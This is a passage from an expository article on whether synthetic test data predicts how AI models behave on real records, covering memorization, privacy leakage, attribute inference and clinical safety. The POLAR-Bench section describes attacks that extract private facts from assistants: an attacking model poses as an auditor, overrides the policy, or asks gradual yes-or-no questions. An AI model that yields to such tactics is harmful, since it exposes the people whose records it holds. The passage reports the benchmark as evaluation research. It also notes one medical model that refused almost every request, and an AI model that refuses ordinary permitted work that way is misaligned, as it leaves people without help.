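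In each set of notes, the team planted four canaries (an invented name, address, number and email address) ten times each, and ranked each one among 10,000 candidates. Without differential privacy, the best of the eight ranks was 387, an exposure of 4.7 bits, and the worst was 9,618, with almost zero exposure. By chance, the best of eight ranks would be 387 or better about 27% of the time. Results were similar when the team planted the canaries 100 times or left them out, so judged by rank, the models had memorized very little.

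The synthetic notes based on the child-protection notes, however, reproduced 4,970 distinct short phrases from the real notes that contained a name or other identifier. Differential privacy reduced this to 1,555, and a stricter setting reduced it only slightly further, to 1,434. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because a model can produce a common surname next to an ordinary word without having memorized either. But someone who ran only a canary test would have had no reason to look for these matches.

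Ramesh and colleagues suggest that repetition explains some of the leaks. Even a rare full name can have common parts, because relatives share a surname and many people share a first name. The model can learn the parts from different notes and combine them. The canaries were fixed sentences about people who appear nowhere else in the data, so they don't test for this kind of leak.

Repetition also weakens differential privacy, which in its usual form protects one note at a time. A child in a long-running case may appear in dozens of notes. In the standard theory, the privacy budget (higher means weaker protection) grows in proportion to the number of notes about a person, so the team's main setting of 8 per note becomes 80 for a child with ten notes. A canary that tests for such leaks would have to be an invented person who appears in many differently worded notes and shares some details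 with real people.

### Models trained on real health records

Medical records pose another problem for these tests, because a model can often work out a diagnosis it never memorized. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts the next events in a patient's record, such as diagnoses and lab results. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV. The researchers gave the model part of a patient's record, with any sensitive diagnosis removed, and checked whether it filled in the diagnosis.

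Prompts containing only a patient's age and sex revealed almost nothing. When Tonekaboni and colleagues supplied the first 50 entries of the record, the AUC for predicting a mental health diagnosis was 0.72. That score could reflect leaked data or sound medical inference. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. In another, the prompt included little about a 48-year-old except a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The researchers flagged that case for further investigation, but the model could have learned from other patients that falls and heavy drinking often go together.

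Researchers can distinguish memory from inference by comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using models trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, and also ran a canary test. The comparison used 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 from outside it. Each prompt contained just enough of the record to single out one patient, and the model continued each prompt 20 times.

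At its best stage of training, the model produced the depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it. For similar patients with no depression diagnosis, the rates were 11.0% and 12.0%, respectively. The model was mostly producing a common diagnosis at roughly the expected rate. An audit without the comparison group would have counted 982 disclosures.

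The team also tested how well the model could reconstruct the next 100 entries of a record. It did slightly better for patients in the training data, by at most 0.7 percentage points.

The canary test gave the clearest sign of memorization. The researchers trained a second model on the same patients after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the label, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The model's AUC for predicting the label was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for the others. To show that the test could detect strong memorization, the researchers also overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and its AUC was 1.000.

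Here the canaries were more sensitive than the tests on real diagnoses, the reverse of the result for the child-protection notes. But an AUC of 0.549 is far from a usable attack, because the attacker would need the preceding medical history just to guess a meaningless label slightly better than chance. Stibbe and colleagues also caution that their depression test used very short prompts and could have missed some memorization.

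Much larger leaks occurred in a language model trained on hospital notes. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left the identifiers in to measure leaks directly. In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations, a total of 3,192 identifiers, which the team checked against the original notes. Some of the ages may match by chance, and some of the names belong to doctors who signed a report.

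De-identifying the notes first would have prevented many, but not all, of these leaks. The researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol abuse or a remark about a death in the family.

The model repeated more of a record when the attacker already had more of it. With a prompt of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), 2.3% of outputs matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row, compared with 28.2% with a prompt of 500 tokens. The same model without the extra training reached 7.2% with the longer prompt, so part of the 28.2% is standard hospital phrasing that any good language model can continue. Memorization rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.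 Stopping the training early enough to avoid memorization would therefore have made the model less accurate.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because their models do. The Yale model was about 160 times as large as the MIMIC-IV one and was trained on free text instead of coded events, with data from less than a twentieth as many patients. A canary result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on hospital records. Li and colleagues planted no canaries, so it is unknown whether a canary test would have predicted the leaks they found.

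### Assistants that can read private records

A model can leak private information that its user lets it read, even if it has memorized none. To test for this, researchers give an assistant an invented person's documents and have another program try to get private facts out of it. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 7,852 test cases in ten domains, including medicine, insurance, recruitment and housing.

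Each case starts as a list of facts about an invented person. Some are necessary for a task, some are private and the rest are irrelevant. A language model turns the list into a document such as a diary entry, an email or a clinic's intake note. It also writes the task and a privacy policy. The assistant gets all three and then exchanges messages with an outside model that requests the necessary and the private facts. The assistant's privacy score is the share of private facts it withholds, and its utility score is the share of necessary facts it provides.

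The policies range from a plain list of forbidden fields to rules that conflict with the task. The outside model may ask directly, pose as an auditor or clinician, try to override the policy with its own instructions, narrow down the answer with yes-or-no questions, or work toward it over several turns. The leading models of spring 2026 withheld more than 99% of the private facts, while SmolLM3-3B, which is small enough to run on a personal device, withheld only 46%. Yes-or-no questions and gradual questioning extracted the most information. Direct requests were easier to resist, so a test that used only those would have made many assistants look safer.

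POLAR-Bench can also show whether a safeguard helps. Adding a privacy check raised the privacy scores of three weak models by 6 to 28 points and changed their utility by less than three points.

Zheng and colleagues did not compare any of these results with real user data. They acknowledge that the people are invented and that the test's external validity depends on how closely the documents resemble real ones. Models ranked in much the same order in all ten domains, but the same process generated all ten, so this agreement can't show that the order would hold for real inboxes or charts.

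The leak rates, at least, may well differ in real use. The scoring program looks for the wording of each private fact, so it misses facts that the assistant reveals in other words. For example, it may not count a mention of "her antiretrovirals" as revealing HIV. Every test case also includes an attempt to get at private facts, which is presumably rare when an assistant books a real appointment. In real use, an assistant may more often volunteer private facts that nobody asked for. It may also be less careful there than in the test if it can recognize invented documents.

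### Guessing traits from what people write

The best evidence for synthetic privacy tests concerns a related risk, that a model will infer something a person never stated. For example, someone who complains online about a particular tram line has probably revealed their city. An earlier study by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that language models could infer traits such as age, income and location from real Reddit comments. The team kept those comments private for ethical and legal reasons, so other researchers could not repeat the test.

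Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a public substitute called SynthPAI. They used GPT-4 to create 300 invented people, each with eight traits and a writing style. Programs playing these people then wrote 7,823 comments on everyday topics across 103 threads, with instructions to stay in character without stating their traits outright. The researchers reviewed every comment by hand, marked which traits a reader could infer and how hard that was, and kept only labels that matched the invented profile. When 40 people tried to tell the synthetic comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time.

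The team then repeated the main experiments from the Reddit study on SynthPAI with 18 language models. Accuracy was about 10% lower than on the real comments, but the models tested in both studies kept their relative order. GPT-4 came first in both, with 76% accuracy on SynthPAI, and larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Some of the 18, such as Claude 3 Opus, were newer than the Reddit study and so are not part of the ranking comparison.

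Synthetic and real comments also led to similar conclusions about a safeguard, commercial anonymizers that remove identifying details. After one of these tools had processed the synthetic comments, GPT-4 could still infer a person's location about half the time from clues that remained. The study of real comments had found that such tools often fail to prevent inference.

GPT-4's accuracy on individual traits was less consistent between the two sets of comments:

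| Trait | Accuracy on SynthPAI | Difference from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 73.0% | +5.2 points |
| Occupation | 73.9% | +2.3 points |
| Location | 80.0% | −0.2 points |
| Income | 66.7% | −4.2 points |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | −4.7 points |
| Sex | 92.8% | −5.0 points |
| Age | 69.4% | −8.9 points |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | −12.3 points |

Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the overall drop to how they built SynthPAI. Real people sometimes state their age, income and city in a single post, and the team avoided such comments because they make the inference trivial. SynthPAI therefore underestimates how often a model would be right about real users.

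The agreement is impressive, but the researchers had advantages that most testers lack. Staab worked on both studies, so the team already knew what the real comments were like. They chose topics from the kinds of Reddit communities that had revealed personal information in the earlier study, and they used the same traits, prompts and scoring. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic comments and came first in the test, which would normally suggest that the test favored it, but it had also come first on the real comments. A hospital that creates synthetic patient records without having studied real ones has no comparable way to check its results.

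Later studies have used SynthPAI in place of real comments more than they have validated it. *Beyond PII* (2025) used 32 of its texts to study how well people can judge what a model could infer about them, and describes SynthPAI as the only public dataset of its kind. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that SynthPAI's people have written fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. The average SynthPAI profile has 26 comments of about 106 characters each, or roughly a page of text. Someone who has posted for ten years has left far more clues, and a model that can combine them would probably infer more about that person than its SynthPAI score suggests.

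## Clinical safety tests on invented cases and on real notes

Hospitals that use language models for clinical work often give them written safety instructions, such as an order to put the patient's welfare first. In 2026 Aman Sharma tested sets of such instructions on both vignettes and real intensive-care data. One set that worked well on the vignettes made most of the models perform worse on the real data. This happened even though vignettes seem well suited to testing instructions, since the tester compares each model with itself.

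### Safety instructions on vignettes and intensive-care summaries

Sharma tested four sets of instructions. Three drew on published guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Coalition for Health AI and the World Health Organization (WHO), and the fourth was Sharma's own framework, GAIF-4. Sharma gave the instructions to teams of models that work on a case together. The models came from four families: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120b. The cases were 400 vignettes and 400 summaries of real intensive-care patients, 200 from MIMIC-IV and 200 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals.

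The main outcome was the "emergent misinformation rate", roughly how often a team makes recommendations that its members did not make when working alone. The table shows how the WHO-based instructions changed this rate. The effect size *d* is the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary from case to case.

| Model | Cases | Change in rate | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
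| GPT-4o-mini | Vignettes | −48% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | MIMIC-IV | +32.4% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | eICU | +41.6% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MIMIC-IV | +9.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | MIMIC-IV | +8.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MIMIC-IV | No significant change | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | eICU | +10.3%, not significant | |

These percentages appear to be relative changes. If GPT-4o-mini's rate without instructions were 30% on all three kinds of case, the instructions would cut it to about 16% on the vignettes and raise it to 40% on MIMIC-IV and 42% on eICU. A hospital that saw only the vignette result would have had reason to adopt the instructions.

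Chance is an unlikely explanation. Because there were six comparisons on real data, Sharma counted a result as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.0083 (0.05 divided by six). Four of the six showed a significant increase, and all four would also pass a threshold of 0.0021, which allows for testing all four sets of instructions in each comparison. No set of instructions significantly lowered the rate in any of the six.

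The design also rules out the simplest objection, that real patients are harder, because harder cases would raise the rate both with and without the instructions and would not by themselves make the instructions harmful. Something about the real cases must have changed what the instructions did, as with the invented safeguard that deleted true warnings from messy notes, but the study can't identify what. Intensive-care patients are sicker than most, take more drugs and have more problems at once, and their summaries probably read differently from vignettes. The eICU result shows that the reversal for GPT-4o-mini was not limited to one Boston hospital, but eICU patients were in intensive care too. The instructions might have backfired just as badly on invented intensive-care patients, or worked well on real patients with sore throats.

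### What the misinformation rate counts

In the specification of GAIF-4, Sharma describes the outcome as a measure of content that emerges spontaneously when models work together. The measure is based first on whether content is new, although the outcome's name suggests false statements. The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study* reported on an earlier preprint by Sharma that used the same idea. In 30% to 56% of the preprint's cases, teams of models produced clinical recommendations that were absent from the individual models' outputs. AI evaluators judged 70% to 87% of these additions dangerous, and some clearly were, such as duplicate prescriptions of blood thinners.

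The evaluators did not consider the other 13% to 30% of the additions dangerous. A team might recommend a kidney test that the patient needs and that no model had recommended alone. If a team made 30 new recommendations without safety instructions and 40 with them, and 24 were dangerous each time, its rate of new recommendations would rise by a third, about as much as GPT-4o-mini's did on MIMIC-IV, but the patients would be no worse off. Instructions to think about patient welfare could plausibly have this effect, especially for a very sick patient, whose case offers more to comment on.

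Sharma also considered whether the instructions might only make the models wordier. A check that used a language model to extract content from the outputs did not support this explanation and produced an even larger effect size, 1.20. Wordiness is not a measure of usefulness, though, since a short recommendation can be new and correct. The study also included about 1,550 severity assessments made after the trials, or one for every 13 trials.

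If an AI system grades severity, its own errors matter. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted mistakes in logs of AI agents working with electronic health records and asked six language models to judge the resulting 416 faulty logs. The models' score for telling unsafe actions from correct ones reached 0.75 when they saw the full log. Seeing the record system's actual replies improved the score by 0.39, so a judge is much less reliable without the underlying data. Reading the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at noticing wrongly reported clinical values, which were already the hardest errors to catch.

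Missing information could distort a comparison between vignettes and real patients. A vignette usually gives the judge everything there is to know about the patient, while a summary of a real stay leaves out most of the chart. The judge may then call a drug dangerous because the summary omits the reason for prescribing it, or approve a drug because the summary omits the patient's allergy to it. Comparing runs on the same summary removes some of this error, unless the instructions also change how the models explain themselves.

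Sharma disclosed a competing interest as the developer of GAIF-4, one of the four sets of instructions. This is less of a concern for the ranking of the four sets, because GAIF-4 did not significantly reduce the rate on real data either. It is more of a concern for the outcome measure, which is one of the four metrics in GAIF-4 and looks more useful when the result is striking. Sharma also wrote the WHO-based instructions, so the result applies to that wording and is little evidence about the WHO guidance itself. The study is good evidence that an effect measured on vignettes can reverse direction on real patients, but weaker evidence that the instructions would have harmed those patients.

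### False advice in discharge notes, online posts and vignettes

The cold-milk example comes from a Mount Sinai study led by Mahmud Omar and published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The study tested something simpler, whether models notice a false medical claim. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, which summarizes the study, two physicians took a set of real MIMIC discharge notes and inserted one invented recommendation into each. Other physicians selected 140 examples of health rumors from more than 760 online posts. The third collection was the 300 vignettes.

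The researchers sent 20 models a total of 158,000 plain requests to check the text for medical errors. They then repeated each request ten times, adding a different kind of faulty argument each time, such as an appeal to popularity. For every version, they asked the models whether the claim was false and whether the argument was faulty. Eleven versions of each request, with two questions per version, make about 3.5 million prompts, which is consistent with the published figure of more than 3.4 million.

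HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, with the plain request, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the altered discharge notes and 8.9% of the online posts. Acceptance was also low for the vignettes. The overall rate was 31.7%, but this depends on how many prompts came from each collection. If the acceptance rate was no higher for the vignettes than for the posts, discharge notes must have supplied between 61% and 69% of the plain prompts. Giving the three collections equal weight would have lowered the overall rate to around 20%.

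Models also differed widely in how many false claims they accepted. In Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, GPT-4o did best at 10.6%, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model, accepted over 60%. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. These models are old by now, so the rates are of little use to a hospital choosing a system today. The difference between the collections is more interesting, because a developer who tested a model only on the vignettes would have concluded that it was good at spotting false advice.

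### Why the models trusted discharge notes

The study used different claims in each collection, so differences between the claims may explain much of the gap. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded from the results that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. That conclusion would have better support if the study had put the same false claims into different styles of writing, as some press accounts mistakenly say it did.

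The false recommendations in the discharge notes included avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. This advice is mundane, specific and close to what doctors say. The online posts included claims that garlic should be inserted into the rectum and that certain foods work as well as prescription blood thinners. Doctors and journalists have publicly rebutted many such rumors, and the rebuttals are probably in the training data of models trained on the internet. A model could therefore do better on the posts even if their informal style does not make it more likely to reject a claim.

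The design rules out some other explanations. The models and the plain request were the same for all three collections, and each text had only one planted error. Length is also an unlikely cause because, according to the website Science-Based Medicine, all the prompts were similar in length and structure. That similarity also limits what the results can show about long charts.

One small experiment in the study varies the tone while holding the claim constant. When the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed the recommendation, overall acceptance rose from about 32% to 35%. If a show of medical authority were the main reason for the 37-point gap between notes and posts, one might expect a rise of more than three points. A whole document in a doctor's voice could have a stronger influence than one added sentence, so this result doesn't rule out Klang's explanation, but it makes the content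 of the claims look more important.

Another gap in the design is that the study reports how often models accepted false claims, without a matching figure for how often they rejected true ones. A model that calls everything false would get a perfect score. Suppose a model flags 54% of the altered discharge notes and 90% of the altered vignettes, and seems much better at the vignettes. If it also flags 10% of unaltered notes and 50% of unaltered vignettes, most of the difference is general suspicion. Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with the formula

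$$d' = z(\text{share of false claims flagged}) - z(\text{share of true claims flagged})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In this example $d'$ is about 1.4 for the notes and 1.3 for the vignettes, so the model is very slightly better at finding errors in the notes. There is some reason to suspect that general suspicion played a part. Science-Based Medicine reports that the models saw faulty arguments in up to 62% of the plain requests, which contained none.

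The MEDEC collection avoids this problem because Ben Abacha and colleagues left 48.7% of its test texts correct. Its test set includes 597 exam-based texts and 328 real hospital notes. Comparing detection rates and false alarms between these two parts would be fairer than comparing discharge notes with rumors, although exam questions and hospital notes still differ in style.

### Vignettes that fooled most models

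Vignettes are not always easier for models than real notes. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Klang et al., 2025) also used 300 physician-validated vignettes, each with one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test. A model failed if it accepted the detail and elaborated on it. Medical Economics (2025) reported an average failure rate of 66%, higher than the 46.1% for real discharge notes in the later study.

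The two studies used similar cases and similar numbers of planted errors. The main difference was probably the task. The later study's prompt asked the models to look for errors, which strongly hinted that there might be one. In the earlier study, the false detail was part of the material a model had to work with. A hospital's summarizing tool is in the same situation as the models in the earlier study, since nobody tells it that a chart contains a mistake. The choice of task can therefore change a failure rate as much as the choice between real and invented patients.

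The earlier study also found that a prompt urging caution lowered the failure rate from 66% to 44%, a relative reduction of a third. This is the same kind of evidence as Sharma's vignette result for the WHO-based instructions, which showed a larger reduction that did not hold on real data. The cautious prompt may well work on real notes, but a hospital should not assume that it will.

### Real consultations and existing benchmarks

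Developers often rely on general benchmarks instead of a dedicated safety test. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined whether those benchmarks indicate how safe a model is on real cases. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford. In these consultations, a family doctor describes a patient and asks a specialist for advice.

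For each case, the team compiled a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option by whether it would help or harm the patient, and how badly. The team then scored 31 language models on what they recommended and what they left out. For case $i$, the safety score is

$$1 - \frac{\min\left(w_{\text{severe}},\ \sum_h w_h\, c_{i,h}\right)}{w_{\text{severe}}}$$

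where $c_{i,h}$ is the number of errors of severity $h$ and $w_h$ is the weight for that severity. With weights of 1, 4 and 10 for mild, moderate and severe errors (chosen here for illustration), a case with one moderate and two mild errors scores 40%. A single severe error brings the score to zero, and further errors make no difference.

The best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Offering only reassurance in every case would have caused severe harm in about 29%. In 76.6% of the models' severe errors, the model left out something important.

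Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. Each benchmark therefore explains about 40% of the variation in safety scores between models. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the better LMArena score would have the lower safety score in about 28% of pairs. The synthetic ranking of Dutch de-identifiers was somewhat more accurate, with 22% of pairs in the wrong order for hospital notes.

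The result for MedQA is more relevant here because its exam questions describe invented patients. MedQA scores had no significant correlation with safety. Exam patients may be a poor guide to real ones, but there are two other possible explanations. Leading models all do very well on MedQA, so their scores differ little. MedQA also asks for the right answer to a question, while the NOHARM score depends on a whole plan of care. A model may choose the right drug and still leave out the follow-up appointment. Testing whether the invented patients explain the result would require applying the NOHARM scoring to invented consultations.

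The 100 cases are edited records. Physicians changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect patients, and the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. Wu and colleagues think the added information may have improved the models' results. They also selected the cases for clarity and clinical interest, so the 9% rate of severe error can't be assumed to hold for all consultations at Stanford.

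NOHARM also affects how to interpret Sharma's result. If three-quarters of severe errors are omissions, a team of models will sometimes correct one by adding a recommendation, and Sharma's main measure would count that correction as misinformation. Wu's team tested a similar setup, in which one or two more models reviewed the first model's advice with instructions to avoid harm. The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models. Picking the best five from many combinations exaggerates the teams' advantage, but the result shows that extra models with a safety prompt can help on cases from real patients.

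The effect of a prompt also depended on the model. Wu and colleagues compared a prompt that told models to limit their recommendations and avoid harm at all costs with one that told them to maximize benefit and minimize harm. Making GPT-5 less restrained improved its safety, because it had been recommending too little, but the same kind of change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe on the same cases. A vignette test of one model is therefore an uncertain guide to how another model will behave on real notes, because both the model and the data differ.

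### Where invented and real cases agree

In the Mount Sinai tests of faulty arguments, the results for vignettes and discharge notes partly agreed. Most of the ten arguments made the models less likely to accept false claims in the notes, and several had the same effect in the vignettes. An appeal to authority made the models more likely to accept false claims in both. A tester with only the vignettes would have correctly warned hospitals about claims endorsed by a senior doctor.

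The same tester would have missed one of the two arguments that raised acceptance in the real notes, the slippery slope, which warns of terrible consequences if the patient ignores the advice. The tester would also have wrongly flagged circular reasoning, which raised acceptance slightly in the vignettes but not in the notes. The increases were small. Across all the material, the slippery slope raised acceptance only from 32% to 34%.

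Omissions were also a major problem in tests on both invented and real cases. They caused most of the severe harm in NOHARM, which used real cases. They were a serious problem on the invented charts of *Synthetic Hospital* and the most widespread one in the Ontario scribe tests. The tasks were very different, so these results match only loosely. Still, a hospital that had seen only the results on invented cases would have known to look for missing information first, and NOHARM suggests that this would have been the right priority.

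Rankings on invented and real text can also agree, as they did for the models that extracted facts from pathology reports and for the two methods of finding omissions in clinical notes. Each of those tests used the same task and scoring method for both kinds of text. The comparisons that found poor agreement changed more than whether the text was real. Sharma's real patients were all in intensive care, the Mount Sinai collections contained different false claims, and the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues compared with NOHARM measured knowledge or popularity. These other differences may explain some of the apparent failure of invented cases to predict results on real data.

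### An experiment that would isolate invention

To learn whether it matters that a patient is invented, a researcher would have to keep everything else the same. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) shows how to do part of this. Its test set has 48 synthetic patients, each with a version in which all the documents agree. Forty-three of them also have a version in which a document from outside the department contains something false or misleading. One such document gives the wrong side of the body, and another mentions a fall three weeks earlier, which might lead a careless reader to think a fresh brain hemorrhage is old. Both versions describe the same patient, so a difference in the results must come from the added information.

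The radiology cases are all invented, so the experiment would need real patients too. It would also need to separate invention from style. Four versions of each case would do this:

| | Hospital style | Vignette style |
|---|---|---|
| **Real patient** | The original discharge note | The same facts, rewritten as a tidy vignette |
| **Invented patient** | An invented note with similar illnesses, abbreviations, gaps and length | A tidy vignette about the invented patient |

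Physicians would plant the same false recommendation in all four versions and keep a copy of each without it, to count false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of planted errors that a model accepts. The gap between real notes and ordinary vignettes then splits in two:

$$p_{\text{real note}} - p_{\text{invented vignette}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{real note}} - p_{\text{invented note}})}_{\text{invention}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{invented note}} - p_{\text{invented vignette}})}_{\text{style}}$$

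If invention accounted for two points of a 37-point gap and style for the other 35, testers could keep using invented patients and write messier notes. Messier notes would not close the gap if invention accounted for most of it. The real cases rewritten as vignettes provide a second estimate of both effects, and would show whether style matters more for real patients than for invented ones, or the reverse.

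Matching also reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose a model accepts 45% of the errors in real notes and 40% in invented ones. With unrelated cases, a researcher would need about 1,500 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With matched pairs, about 625 pairs are enough if the model answers the two cases differently in a fifth of them.

The same four versions could test a safeguard such as Sharma's instructions. The researcher would run every version with and without them and calculate

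$$(R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}})_{\text{real}} - (R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}})_{\text{invented}}$$

where $R$ is the rate of dangerous recommendations. A result near zero would mean that the instructions work equally well on real and invented patients of the same kind. Sharma's comparison has this form, but its two groups also differed in how ill the patients were. Invented intensive-care patients would be the most useful addition to it.

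Producing the matched notes would be the hard part. Liu and colleagues found that a language model rewriting a real note can drop facts from it, possibly including the one that exposes the planted error. Clinicians would have to check that each version still contains the evidence against the false claim. They would also need to replace the blanks that de-identification leaves in MIMIC notes with surrogate identifiers, or put similar blanks in the invented notes. Otherwise, a model could tell real notes from invented ones by the blanks alone.

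## Failures that appeared with real patients after tests on invented cases

Some AI health tools have done well on invented patients and then disappointed their users. Such a case counts against using invented cases only if the tool did worse in use and the invented cases were the reason. IBM's Watson for Oncology is probably the most famous example, but the evidence for both points is weak.

### Watson for Oncology

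IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center trained Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments for individual patients. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented the previous summer. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and raised serious questions about how IBM had built the product's content. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* adds that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found the errors while the company was promoting the product to hospitals around the world.

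According to the slides, Watson's training was mostly to blame. Doctors had given it hypothetical patients, which the documents called "synthetic" cases, instead of real ones. Best Practice AI, which compiled several press reports, says there were few cases and only one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. One example in the slides was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

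IBM told reporters that this was "not an accurate or timely representation" (Fortune, 2018) and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. It said it had released 11 software updates in a year. It also maintained that Watson's advice drew on data from real patients, but the documents contradicted this. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the advice about the bleeding man came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient.

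Nobody has shown that Watson injured anyone. Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, says that no patient died because of the advice, and Fortune says that no patients were harmed, but neither mentions a study that followed patients to check. Doctors made the final decisions, and some of them seem to have ignored the software. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases," according to Gizmodo Australia. If doctors rejected the bad recommendations, the lack of known injuries is weak evidence of how many there were.

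The published documents also don't show how much of the trouble came from inventing the patients and how much from relying on so few doctors. IBM used the synthetic cases to train Watson, and the reports mention no synthetic test that Watson passed before failing on real patients. The small number of doctors may have mattered more. Gizmodo Australia points out that Watson may have passed the treatment preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors on to other hospitals. If the same one or two doctors had chosen treatments for a few hundred real patients, Watson would still have learned those preferences. Inventing the patients could have made things worse, because a doctor who makes up a lung cancer patient may not think to add a bleeding problem.

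### Members of the public with a chatbot

A randomized experiment at the University of Oxford provides much better evidence. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how well three language models did alone with how well people did when using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

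Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patients. Three groups each had to consult a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before answering. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The team collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

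| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the best action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did far worse than the models they consulted. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of responses and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

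The loss occurred in two steps. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but they did so in only about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in only seven of those 16 did the participant mention more symptoms later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and left the participant to choose among them. The conditions participants listed were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%. Some advice was also inconsistent. Two people described a possible brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to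 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The use of invented patients can't explain this gap, because every part of the experiment used the same ten. The test of the models alone left out the person who has to decide what to mention and which answer to believe. A test on real patients' charts would have the same fault if a researcher pasted in the whole chart.

Exam questions did not predict users' results any better. The team selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on the matching questions, but fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer.

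The participants were not ill, which limits how far the result applies to real patients. Someone with a real headache may be frightened and forget to mention a stiff neck. But they can also answer follow-up questions about the pain that a participant can't, because the participant knows only what the scenario says.

The three models are also old. Newer studies with real patients are more encouraging, but they tested something different. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital, funded by Google's parent company, in which physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98.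 The physicians' presence also removed much of the danger that Bean and colleagues had found, because no patient had to act on the chatbot's advice alone.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues that examined what patients planned to do after using an AI symptom tool and what they then did. The tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care. Neither study compared the system alone with the same system used by patients, so they don't show whether newer models have closed the Oxford gap.

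### Simulated users

Testing with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also had a model act as the patient in one of their scenarios and consult each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

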